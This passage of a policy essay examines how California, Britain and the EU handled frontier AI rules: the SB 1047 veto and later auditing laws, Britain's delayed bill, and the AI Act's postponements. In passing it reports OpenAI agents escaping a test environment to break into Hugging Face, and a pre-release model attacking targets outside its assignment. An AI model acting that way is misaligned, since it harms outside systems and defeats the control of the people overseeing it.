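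Agenda limitation would have that effect, but so could several other causes. Kraus thinks foreign leaders may have wanted to avoid a quarrel with Trump, and he also points to lobbying and competition with China. French policy had changed before Trump returned to office. In late 2023 France joined Germany and Italy in opposing EU rules for general-purpose models, about 18 months after France had proposed such rules. In between, the French AI company Mistral had raised €105 million, and one of its co-founders, a former French minister, warned that the costs of complying with EU law could kill the company.

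Politicians probably also wanted to claim credit. A president who hosts a summit can announce €109 billion of investment that evening, which is likely to win more votes than a definition of severe risk.

Fear of blame explains what happened to the thresholds more plausibly than it explains the declarations, since few voters read declarations and voluntary promises impose losses on nobody. If governments had agreed on what counts as a severe risk, anyone could have seen when a model reached that point and asked what ministers had done about it. This is speculation, and the thresholds may simply have been too difficult to define.

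Several governments paid for evidence, which counts against the idea that they wanted to stay ignorant. Britain committed £100 million to its AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute), and the United States, Japan, Canada and South Korea set up similar institutes or announced plans to. Chatham House says that major AI companies spend more than that in a single week, so governments were still paying for far less knowledge than the companies had. The institutes also kept cooperating when the summit declarations changed. Kraus lists joint testing by several institutes and an agreement between the British and Canadian ones, which suggests that officials kept working on a subject their leaders had stopped mentioning.

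Governments did much less to prepare to act on what they learned. The New Delhi declaration sets no date or trigger for dealing with severe risks, and none of the summits created a body with the power to stop a dangerous release.

There is little testimony about motives. The unnamed British source talked about wording, and a source close to the organizers of the Paris summit told reporters that America's refusal was expected because of its resistance to strict regulation. Neither mentioned blame, but that is only weak evidence that avoiding blame wasn't a motive.

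## California's veto, its expert group and the laws that followed

In 2024 the California legislature went further than any of the summits by passing SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to switch off their most powerful models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September and announced a group of experts the same day, which looks like passing the buck. But exactly a year later he signed a law on the same subject.

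### What SB 1047 required and why Newsom vetoed it

Under the bill, developers of the largest models would have had to submit safety plans to the state attorney general. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reports that the attorney general could have held developers liable if a model they directly controlled caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. Before training a model, developers would also have needed a way to shut it down completely, according to a clause quoted in Digital Trends' *California governor vetoes expansive AI safety bill*. The bill would have imposed duties on companies that supply computing power for training and created a state Board of Frontier Models to oversee developers.

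In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom objected that the bill covered only the most expensive models, which he thought could give the public a false sense of security because smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous. He also said the bill ignored whether a company was using its system in a high-risk setting, and so applied strict standards to even a large model's most basic functions. He wanted rules based on an "empirical trajectory analysis", meaning evidence about how AI systems and their abilities were developing.

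The objection about small models is an odd reason for a veto. If small models are dangerous too, that is an argument for a wider law, and a law covering only large ones would still have addressed part of the danger. The objection about where models are used applies better to harms such as a bad medical decision than to the catastrophes the bill addressed. A model that can help someone attack a power grid can do so even if its maker sells it as a homework aid. The request for evidence is more reasonable, particularly for a bill that made developers liable for harm.

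Newsom kept the risks of AI on the agenda even as he vetoed the bill. He wrote that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and that a California-only approach might well be warranted if Congress did nothing. On the same day he signed a bill requiring the state's emergency office to analyse the threats that generative AI poses to critical infrastructure.

He also pointed out that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. Value The Markets' *California Gov. Gavin Newsom signs landmark bill creating AI safety measures* describes the veto as siding with technology companies, which had said the requirements were too rigid. He may have agreed with them, given in to them, or feared being blamed if they left the state.

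### An expert group that could only advise

Three academics led the group, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (2024). They were Fei-Fei Li, who co-directs Stanford's institute for human-centered AI, Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Newsom asked them to help develop "workable guardrails", starting with the analysis he said the bill lacked. He also promised to work with the legislature on this in its next session.

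The group could only advise. Its leaders planned to publish a final report by summer 2025 for the governor and legislature's "consideration" (*Update from the Co-Leads of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, 2024). Unlike the American base-closing lists, the report would have no effect if the legislature ignored it.

The group published a draft in March 2025. KALW's *California proposes recommendations for AI legislation* (2025) lists its four main proposals:

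- require companies to disclose risks and vulnerabilities,
- have an independent third party evaluate the models,
- protect whistleblowers,
- and assess whether the government needs a system for receiving reports of harmful models.

The final version, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) by Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, came out on 17 June. According to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, the report concluded that balancing innovation and safety required evaluations by an independent outside party. The report's first author, Rishi Bommasani, is the computer scientist who called for a high standard of evidence in 2024. The four proposals are consistent with that position because they mostly regulate process.

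Cuéllar has since become chief global affairs officer at Anthropic, one of the companies such rules would bind. His move makes it easier for critics to question the group's independence, though it doesn't show that Anthropic influenced the report.

### What SB 53 kept and what it dropped

Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025. Supporters said it drew on recommendations from the expert group and the industry.

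| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plans | Submit to the attorney general | Publish on the company's website |
| Full shutdown | Developers must be able to do it | No requirement |
| Attorney general's power | Hold developers liable for harm or imminent threats | Seek civil penalties for breaking the act's rules |
| State oversight | Board of Frontier Models | Emergency office receives incident reports |
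| Suppliers of computing power | Covered | Not covered |
| Public computing cluster | Planned | Planned |

SB 53 requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the danger is imminent, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025). The act also protects employees who report serious risks. An earlier version also protected contractors, and the committee notes that legislators changed the bill to address opponents' concerns.

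Companies objected to the act much less than they had to SB 1047. Anthropic endorsed it and said it formalized safety practices that many companies already followed voluntarily. A governor who signs such a law gets little blame from industry and can claim credit for acting.

Newsom's objections to SB 1047 also apply to SB 53. It requires only large frontier developers to publish a safety plan, so a small company with a dangerous specialized model is exempt. The requirement also doesn't depend on where people use the model. A good defence of SB 53 is that it asks for much less, so covering the wrong companies matters less, and that publishing safety plans is a sensible first step when evidence is thin. But this defence suggests that Newsom's real objection to SB 1047 was how much it demanded, not which models it covered.

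SB 53 therefore only partly counters the suspicion that Newsom used the experts to bury the subject. The law followed within a year and contained much of what they had proposed, but it left out SB 1047's shutdown requirement, board and liability for harm.

### Who answers for a private verifier's mistake

SB 53 did not require anyone outside a company to check its safety tests. On 9 September 2026, Newsom signed two bills about who could carry out these checks.

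SB 813 lets the state's Government Operations Agency designate private auditors as "independent verification organizations" if they have shown expertise in assessing AI risks. The office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the law, says it carries out one of the expert panel's main recommendations. But nobody has to hire a verifier or undergo an audit to develop or operate an AI system in California, according to the full text in GovBuddy's *SB 813*.

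Under SB 813, the agency decides who qualifies as a verifier, but applicants propose the benchmarks and methods they will use, which leaves much of the technical question of how to measure danger to private organizations. AB 1405 instead concerns whether a company's internal controls meet state law. From January 2029, only registered auditors may make that judgement, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. They may not review their own earlier work, or accept an audit if a financial interest could reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity.

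If a verifier approves a model that later helps someone shut down a water system, the agency can suspend the verifier or end its designation for reasons such as a conflict of interest, a misleading report or doubtful competence. Under AB 1405, the agency can also remove an auditor from the registry and refer the case to the attorney general. Victims can still sue the developer, and the court may consider the audit, but the audit does not settle the case. SB 813 creates no separate right to sue the verifier. The agency must publish a statement that its criteria are not an endorsement of any AI system.

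Everyone involved would have something to point to. The developer could cite the audit, the verifier could cite the state's criteria, and the agency could cite its disclaimer. (Disclaimers like this are ordinary legal caution, and this one may mean nothing more.)

Politicians gave up no power of their own by passing SB 813, however, because California officials had not been testing frontier models. The verifiers would take over work that companies had been doing themselves. Legislators also turned down the original version of the bill, which would have given developers civil immunity for harm caused by a model that a private body had certified, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee (2025). But the final law lacks the state AI safety commission that the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses (2026) described in January. A commission would have given the public an official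 body to hold responsible.

Another weakness is that developers are allowed to pay the verifiers. The payment can't depend on the result, but a verifier that finds too many problems may not get hired again. Rif Saurous, who works at the auditing nonprofit METR, told a state senate hearing that auditors felt "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies.

### When a start date is preparation

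California's auditing laws start late, as do New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. The RAISE Act requires large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents, and SB 315 provides for audits.

| Law | What begins | Date |
|---|---|---|
| New York, RAISE Act | The act takes effect | January 2027 |
| California, SB 813 | Criteria for verifiers must be ready | January 2028, later moved up to May 2027 |
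| Illinois, SB 315 | Audits | 2028 |
| California, AB 1405 | Only registered auditors may audit | January 2029 |

A late start is preparation if the duty depends on something that doesn't exist yet and somebody has the job of creating it in the meantime. Audits easily meet the first condition, because a state can't sensibly require them before there are auditors and standards for auditors to work from. The late start in Illinois will look like preparation if officials decide well before 2028 who may audit and which standards they must use.

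Publishing a safety plan takes much less preparation. SB 53 took effect about three months after Newsom signed it, and most of the large developers that New York wants to regulate already have to publish such plans in California. New York may still need time to set up an office that can read the reports. If it isn't doing that work, its start date looks more like deferral.

California's SB 813 gave the agency almost 16 months from the signing to write its criteria. Nine days after the signing, Newsom ordered it to finish by 1 May 2027, which cut the time by about half. Either the original deadline gave the agency much more time than it needed or the new one is too optimistic. Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* reports that he also told the agency to complete key work on the registry of auditors by December 2027. He did not bring forward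 the ban on unregistered auditors, which still starts in 2029.

All of these California dates fall after Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so his successor will have to deal with any complaints about cost or any scandal over a careless verifier. That fits the pattern of claiming credit early and leaving the problems until later, but auditing laws passed in a governor's last months would almost inevitably take effect after he left. Whatever the motive, a distant date also gives Congress more time to override a state law before it has any effect.

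### The shutdown requirement returns

Newsom's order of 18 September 2026 also set up a second expert group. It followed a cyberattack in which hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped a testing environment, according to a state lawsuit, and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI* quotes him as saying, "The stakes are too high to wait or delay action." Among other things, he asked the group to consider an emergency "kill switch" for frontier models. CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* notes that the bill he vetoed two years earlier had contained a similar requirement. His veto message had not mentioned that requirement.

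The first group took almost nine months to report, and the second took two. The second group's report went further than SB 1047 on shutdowns. It proposed requiring developers to show that they can shut a model down, and letting state officials order a shutdown if there is compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe. The order would take effect immediately, though developers could challenge it in court, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. The report also recommended mandatory independent testing, a 48-hour deadline for reporting critical incidents, and whistleblower protection for contractors, whom legislators had dropped from SB 53.

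These recommendations were not binding either. In KALW's *Newsom lays out some goals for last six weeks in office* (2026), Newsom said he wanted the legislature to act within 30 days because otherwise it would take five or six months. But the old legislature's session ended on 30 November, and the new one planned to meet for only a couple of hours on 7 December before breaking until January. CalMatters' *Newsom plans executive order to fast-track AI safety laws* (2026) reports that on 1 December Newsom said he would issue another order so that agencies could prepare for bills that had not yet passed. The decision will probably fall to Governor-elect Xavier Becerra, who says he intends to move quickly.

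### Was it buck-passing?

Newsom did not pass the buck in the full sense. He made the unwelcome decision to veto the bill himself in 2024, and he signed his name to the reasons. The experts couldn't pass or block a law, so he could not easily have blamed them for the lack of one. But they did give him an answer to anyone who accused him of doing nothing, and later some backing for a milder law.

The referral also looks like a serious attempt to learn something. The group met its announced dates, and legislators used its work in SB 53 and SB 813. A governor who only wanted to stall would have had little reason to sign either bill. He didn't mention blame in his published reasons, but that proves little about his motives.

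Legislators first adopted the parts of SB 1047 that companies could accept. Newsom took up the shutdown requirement, one of the costly parts, only after a widely reported attack had made it easier to defend. CalMatters says he is widely expected to run for president, so he may have been jumping on the bandwagon. He may equally have changed his mind for a good reason, because agents escaping a test environment are the sort of evidence he had said was missing in 2024. It would be much easier to tell which if his veto message had named the kind of evidence that would persuade him.

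## Britain's postponed bill on the most powerful AI models

In 2024 Labour promised a law on the most powerful AI models, but by the beginning of December 2026 it had not introduced one. A British government chooses when to introduce its own bills and can put one off without a vote, so ministers have never had to reject a frontier AI bill in public, as Newsom did when he vetoed SB 1047.

### The promise and the first delays

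Labour's manifesto for the July 2024 election promised binding regulation for the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models. The King's Speech of 17 July 2024, which set out the new government's plans for Parliament, said more cautiously that the government would "seek to establish" suitable legislation. The government's list of bills for the session did not include one on AI.

Even this was a break with earlier policy. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) traces the British preference for waiting to 2016, when a committee of MPs wanted further study before any regulation. Conservative governments then told existing regulators to deal with the uses of AI, and left its development alone. Because this reluctance is older than most of the warnings about frontier AI, fear of blame for ignoring them can't have started it, but could have helped to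 keep it going.

In November 2024 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, told a Financial Times conference that he would legislate the following year. In February 2025 The Guardian reported that a bill ministers had meant to publish before Christmas would not appear before the summer. Unnamed Labour sources said the government wanted to stay close to the new Trump administration. In June 2025 The Guardian reported a further delay of at least a year. Kyle now planned to introduce a "comprehensive" bill in the next session of Parliament, and it would also cover AI companies' use of copyrighted work.

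A wider bill had some merit. According to evidence submitted to a UK parliamentary inquiry, the promised bill would cover only "tomorrow's models, not today's", and would do little about systems such as ChatGPT. But a bill on frontier models would have affected only a few companies, whereas artists and technology companies were already fighting hard over copyright. Combining the two subjects made a quick law less likely, whether or not Kyle intended that.

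### Reasons given in 2026

The opening of the next session in 2026 did not settle the matter. Kanishka Narayan, then a junior minister for AI, kept referring MPs to existing laws. In January he listed those on data protection, competition, equality and online safety, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a record of parliamentary questions. The same record shows that in April an MP asked about requiring independent safety assessments before anyone developed AI with dangerous offensive capabilities. Narayan replied that the vast majority of AI systems should be regulated at the point of use.

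This, like Newsom's objection to SB 1047 about where companies use their models, fits a medical mistake better than a danger that arises before a model reaches customers. OpenAI's agents were still in a test when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, so there was no customer for a hospital or banking regulator to supervise.

Andy Burnham became prime minister that month and gave Narayan a seat at the cabinet table. The government's AI update of 7 September listed no frontier AI bill. A week later more than 70 MPs and peers asked Burnham to support the MP Alex Sobel's proposed ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that could surpass human control. The government said this was not the right approach, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026). On 23 September Narayan (2026) told Liam Byrne, chair of the Commons business committee, in a letter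 that he was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

He was more definite at Labour's autumn conference, where he argued that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence. He said copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model in Britain, and the country lacked the energy and data centres anyway. So he was not going to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill".

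Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, put this argument to John Buyers, a lawyer specializing in AI, who said Narayan was overstating the law. Owners may sue a developer who trains a model on their work without a licence, but that is different from the developer being forbidden to train it. The argument also doesn't cover the models that matter most. Companies in the United States and China build nearly all of them, and British copyright law does little to stop people in Britain from using a model trained abroad. The picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI in London but dropped its claim about training because it accepted that it had no evidence the training had happened in Britain.

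### An institute that can test but not stop

While ministers postponed the bill, another part of the government was finding out what the models could do. The AI Security Institute was founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and Kyle renamed it in February 2025. He said it would concentrate on serious risks such as weapons and cyberattacks, and would leave bias and free speech to others. (The new name probably also went down better in Washington.)

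The institute employs more than a hundred technical experts. It can test a model if the developer agrees, publish what it finds and advise ministers, but it can't block a release. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by Byrne's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, describes the institute as "not a regulator". The report adds that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee access to a model before release, or any action if the institute and the company disagree about the model's safety.

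The institute's warnings became more specific in 2026. In May it reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that models were improving at its cyber tasks faster than the earlier trend suggested. In September, according to The Next Web, it reported that a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had carried out unrequested simulated attacks on targets outside its assignment in about 29 per cent of runs, compared with about 6 per cent for an earlier OpenAI model. The test ran without OpenAI's filters against cyber misuse, so these figures don't show how often the public version would behave this way.

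The institute's access to new models depended on the American government as well as on the companies. The Trump administration had blocked testing bodies outside the United States from examining new frontier models, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. By 12 October the institute was testing models again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The British government said this followed work with developers and the American government, according to WAM's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026).

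An adviser without powers has advantages in learning about a danger. A company may show more to scientists who cannot fine it, and the scientists can publish an awkward result without having to decide what to do about it.

The same arrangement can help a minister avoid blame. When the MP asked about compulsory safety assessments in April, Narayan could answer that the institute was building an evidence base. This showed that the government was doing something, without any company having lost anything. After an accident, a minister could also say that leading experts had examined the model.

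That defence would be weak. Like the scientists who write the International AI Safety Report, the institute makes no decisions that ministers could blame it for, and its warnings make it harder for ministers to claim ignorance.

### The prime minister publishes the warning

Burnham received such a warning by letter on 29 November 2026. The institute told him it believed, though it was highly uncertain, that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. It said companies were using AI to build their next models, and the prospect of AI improving itself without human involvement had come much closer in recent months. The institute also wrote that there is "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems, as quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for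 global action*.

Prime Minister Andy Burnham read parts of the letter to the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs, the next day and published it that afternoon. He would not have done this if he wanted to keep the issue off the agenda, and he can't now say that nobody told him about it. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) includes a transcript in which he called the day "the start of a new conversation about AI", although Labour had promised its AI law more than two years earlier.

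The measures he announced did not include that law. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists a new cabinet committee chaired by Burnham and a plan to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI during Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, the group of large economies. The compact would commit countries to human control of AI, openness about risks, independent checks on developers and keeping AI away from bad actors. Burnham said the world could not wait until the leaders' summit in November 2027.

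An international agreement could let a British government share the decision, and the blame, with nineteen or more others. If the talks failed, ministers could say they had tried. But the government also has a good practical reason to seek such an agreement, because Parliament can't easily control a company in California.

### Powers added to another bill

The closest thing to a frontier AI law is a clause in a different bill. In a speech on 12 October, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) promised that "we will legislate wherever necessary" and said the government would look at strengthening the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which sets security rules for essential services such as energy and water. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute told ITPro, in *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, that the plans contained "no new regulatory power,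 no timetable and no obligation on AI developers".

A week later, on 19 October, the government did propose a power by tabling an amendment on AI incidents, with detailed rules and a consultation to follow, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*.

Accounts of its reach differ. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, describes very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, make them test their models and penalize those that refuse. The bill could cover an AI developer as a critical supplier if, for example, an energy company used its model. Miller, in *Cyber security*, describes a much narrower clause that lets the government gather information after people lose oversight or control of an AI agent and an incident follows, while reports of near misses remain voluntary. Miller's company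 monitors AI agents, so he has a commercial interest in stricter rules. Still, it is not a good sign that when the MP Chi Onwurah asked for an example of what the clause would cover, the minister couldn't give one and said he might have to write to her.

Smith also objects that the government added the clause at the last substantive stage for amendments, which left very little time for scrutiny. The low visibility may have suited ministers, but adding the clause to a bill already in the House of Lords was also the fastest route available. Parliament had still not passed the bill at the start of December.

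### The case for waiting and the case for a law

The government's best argument is economic. Byrne's committee used estimates from the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, to calculate that AI could make the British economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years. Britain has few frontier developers, so it needs access to foreign models, and a demanding law could make companies release them later or not at all. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI which found that, compared with the United States, companies had delayed or withheld 7 per cent of model releases in Britain and 11 per cent in the European Union. The difference between Britain and the EU may roughly indicate the effect of heavier regulation on releases. The British figure shows that companies sometimes hold models back even from a country with no frontier AI law.

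Washington's temporary block on foreign testers makes the diplomatic argument stronger than it looked in February 2025. If a law angered the Trump administration, the institute could lose its access, and Britain would know less about the models it was trying to regulate. Supporters of a law can also cite the block, because it shows how easily Britain can lose access that depends on goodwill. Britain could require companies to have their models tested before selling them there, but that wouldn't cover models that companies were still using only in their own American laboratories.

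Some politicians also prefer existing regulators on principle. Lord Harper, a former Conservative minister, told the Lords in June that he did not support a single AI regulator and wanted existing ones to apply shared principles (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Ofcom and the Financial Conduct Authority each know their own industry better than a new body would. But Britain has at least 13 regulators with some responsibility for AI and none dedicated to it, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*. These regulators told MPs and peers in February that they were short of money.

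That hearing was part of an inquiry by the Joint Committee on Human Rights, whose members come from both houses. On 14 September the committee called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. It was concerned about harm to people's rights from all kinds of AI, so it wanted much more than Labour had promised. Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer who has written his own AI bill, also wants a law that covers every sector. In *Parliamentary One Pager AI Bill*, Holmes (2026) argues that the "wait and see" approach is no longer acceptable.

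Byrne's committee was more concerned with frontier models. In November it listed ten gaps in British law, including no compulsory incident reports, no protection for whistleblowers and no power to halt a deployment. It asked for an AI safety and security bill in the next session of Parliament, and for a regulator, separate from the institute, with the power to pause risky training or prohibit a release, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. The committee had heard that companies set different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether their models meet them.

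The two committees agree that ministers should stop waiting, but one wants a bill on human rights and the other wants a bill on catastrophic risks, which would be very different laws. Ministers could use that disagreement to justify further delay, or they could start with incident reports and whistleblower protection, which cost developers relatively little.

The long wait also has an economic cost, because companies can plan more easily for rules they know, even ones they dislike. In a Lords debate in January, one speaker complained that companies had to prepare for heavy-handed measures while the government left them "in a state of flux" (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

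### The five tests

Britain does best at paying for evidence. The institute has far more money than its American counterpart, and the autumn Budget added £500 million for testing frontier AI, for cyber defences and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils. Downing Street did not say how much of this would go to testing. But ministers could have obtained much more evidence cheaply by requiring companies to report incidents.

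Kyle set a date of 2025 and missed it, and "wherever necessary" includes neither a date nor a trigger. The institute's letter would have been a natural occasion to name a trigger. For example, Burnham could have said that he would introduce a bill if a developer refused the institute access, or if the institute's tests showed that a model had a particular ability.

The institute had a task but no power to act on what it found. Ministers only partly passed the buck, because they visibly kept the decision about whether to legislate. Their reasons for not legislating changed several times.

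| When | Reason for having no frontier AI bill yet | What had changed |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Stay close to Washington (unnamed sources) | Trump had taken office |
| June 2025 | Prepare a wider bill that covers copyright | The copyright dispute had grown |
| January to April 2026 | Existing rules and regulators cover AI | Nothing obvious |
| Autumn 2026 | Copyright law already prevents frontier training in Britain | Pressure for a ban, but not the law |
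| October to November 2026 | Amend the cyber bill and seek a global agreement | The agent attacks and the institute's warning |

Some of these changes followed real events. The copyright argument is the hardest to take seriously, because it appeared only after the Hugging Face attack had made the earlier reason less convincing, and it did not address the danger people were worried about. A change of prime minister could explain some of the changes, but Narayan gave both the earlier reason and the copyright argument.

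The little testimony available does not mention fear of blame. Burnham told the Liaison Committee that he "had to be persuaded" to put an AI minister in the cabinet, according to LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*. He also said it was "unbelievable" how quickly AI had grown as an issue since July. If he was being candid, frontier AI was not a high priority until the autumn, and other bills went ahead of an unfinished one that few voters were asking for. That explanation, together with the desire for economic growth and good relations with Washington, accounts for most of the delay up to the summer of 2026. It is less convincing afterwards, when Burnham was warning of a dangerous tipping point but still had no frontier AI bill to propose.

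## The European Union's postponed and unpostponed duties

Unlike Britain, the European Union already has a law that covers frontier AI. The AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and its duties were due to begin in stages until August 2027. The duties that the EU postponed in July 2026 concern uses of AI, such as hiring, while the duties on companies that build the most capable models began on time. People often describe the postponement as a delay to the whole Act, a description that Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) calls incomplete.

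### Two parts of one law

The Act's rules on high-risk systems depend on what people use the AI for. Legal 500 lists recruitment, credit checks, health insurance, education, law enforcement and critical infrastructure among the covered areas. The rules also cover AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices, toys and lifts. A company that sells software for ranking job applicants has to manage its risks and show that it meets the Act's requirements, even if the software is simple and is not frontier AI.

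A separate part of the Act applies to providers of general-purpose models, however their customers use the models. Every provider must document its model, tell companies that build on it what it can and can't do, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of models with "systemic risk" have further duties. The Act presumes that a model has this risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

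These providers must test their models for weaknesses, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from cyberattack, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Models released under an open licence are not exempt. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the risks include chemical and biological incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control over the model, much like the dangers ministers described in Seoul.

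| Duty or power | Original start | Start after the July 2026 changes |
|---|---|---|
| Duties on high-risk uses, such as hiring | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| Duties on high-risk AI in products, such as lifts | August 2027 | August 2028 |
| Duties on providers of general-purpose models | August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's power to investigate and fine those providers | August 2026 | Unchanged |

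The two parts can overlap. If an employer uses a product built on a frontier model to rank applicants, the product is a high-risk system and the model's provider has separate duties.

### Why the high-risk duties moved

The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) changed the dates. It took effect on 27 July, two weeks after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and six days before the first high-risk duties would have begun. The attack played no part in the decision, because the Parliament had settled its position on 16 June and the Council, which represents the member governments, had agreed on 29 June.

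The Omnibus justifies the delay by pointing out that technical standards were late. The Act states its requirements in general terms, and companies rely on these standards for the details. The Omnibus argues that keeping the original date without them risked a large increase in costs.

It also cites late guidance and delays in setting up national authorities to supervise the rules. Those were the responsibility of the Commission, which is the EU's executive arm, and of the member governments. So governments postponed the duties partly because they had not finished their own work. The reason could still be valid, since a small company selling hiring software in August 2026 could have faced a duty with no standard to follow and, in some countries, no authority to ask about it.

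In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, had also asked in an open letter for a two-year pause in the duties on both general-purpose models and high-risk systems. The Commission ruled out any pause at the time, but in November it proposed one for the duties on high-risk systems. More than 120 civil society groups and trade unions opposed the Commission's wider plan to loosen digital rules, which included the AI proposal, calling it a rollback of people's rights.

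The companies got only part of what they had asked for. Lobbying may still partly explain why the high-risk rules were postponed and the duties on models were not, because the high-risk rules affect thousands of European employers and manufacturers, while most frontier developers are American. But the missing standards can also explain this difference. The duties on models did not depend on those standards, so the Commission could hardly have used their absence to justify postponing them.

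Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* describes how the Commission first wanted the high-risk duties to begin within six or 12 months of its own decision that standards and other tools were available. The Parliament and the Council rejected this and chose fixed dates. Companies can plan around fixed dates more easily, and nobody can postpone them by declaring that the standards still aren't ready, but legislators can vote to change them, as they can with automatic pension cuts.

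Both new dates fall before the next European elections in 2029, so most of the politicians who approved the delay will still be in office when the duties begin. The delay is therefore a poor way to leave the consequences to successors. The Commission also appears to be preparing for the duties. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), which the advocacy group Future of Life Institute publishes, reports that the Commission has released a draft template for the fundamental rights assessments that some users of high-risk systems must carry out from December 2027, and is taking comments until January.

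The delay has a lasting effect that the dates alone don't show. The Act covers a high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin only if its design later changes significantly. Under the Omnibus, if a company has sold even one unit before the deadline, it can go on selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements. A hiring system launched in November 2027 could therefore stay outside them indefinitely, whereas under the old timetable it would have had to comply from the first day. (Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.)

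### Leaving the details to standards bodies

Two private organizations, CEN and CENELEC, were writing the standards through a joint committee called JTC 21, according to the compliance website Agentliability EU. Their members are national standards bodies, and many of the experts drafting the standards come from companies. Following a standard is voluntary, but once the EU has formally recognized it, a company that meets it is presumed to comply with the law.

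If the law says that a hiring system must be accurate, someone still has to decide how to measure accuracy, on which groups of applicants, and how many errors are too many. These decisions affect who gets rejected for a job, even though they look technical. Leaving them to a standards committee therefore transfers real influence to it and is a form of buck-passing.

Politicians can also blame the standards committee for being late. It could not postpone the Act, but its delay gave legislators a reason to do so. That reason protects politicians less than it seems to, because the Omnibus mentions another possible source of technical detail, "common specifications", which the Commission can adopt itself and which were also late.

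There is a good case for using standards bodies anyway. Engineers know more than legislators about testing a lift or a medical device, and the EU was using these bodies' standards for product safety decades before anyone warned about frontier AI. The case is harder to make for hiring, because deciding what error rate is fair is partly a moral question.

Some frontier developers want more of this approach. MLex's *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI* reports that leading companies were pressing for industry-led safety standards in September 2026, while governments were examining the hacking incidents. If the EU agreed, the companies would have much more say over what their own duties mean in technical terms.

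### The code of practice for model providers

The EU used a different kind of delegation for general-purpose models. Independent experts drafted a code of practice after consulting companies and other groups, and the EU published it on 10 July 2025. Its chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter is meant for providers of models with systemic risk.

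The code is voluntary. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed it, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). Meta did not, and X signed only the safety and security chapter. A company that does not sign must still obey the Act and show in some other way that it does.

Signing a code of practice gives a company less legal protection than meeting a recognized standard. The Omnibus says that codes have "limited legal effect" and create no presumption that a company complies. Providers may rely on a code that has been officially assessed as adequate, but the Commission can still investigate them. Like California's expert groups, the people who drafted the code cannot enforce anything, so it would be hard for politicians to shift blame onto them.

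The code came out only 23 days before the duties on general-purpose models began, but the EU kept to its date. Evidently it didn't always consider a lack of time to prepare a good enough reason to postpone. The comparison with the postponed duties is a little unfair, because the Commission can talk directly to a few dozen model providers, and it gave them a year before it could fine anyone. It can't talk directly to every company that sells or uses hiring software.

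### What the Commission has done with its powers

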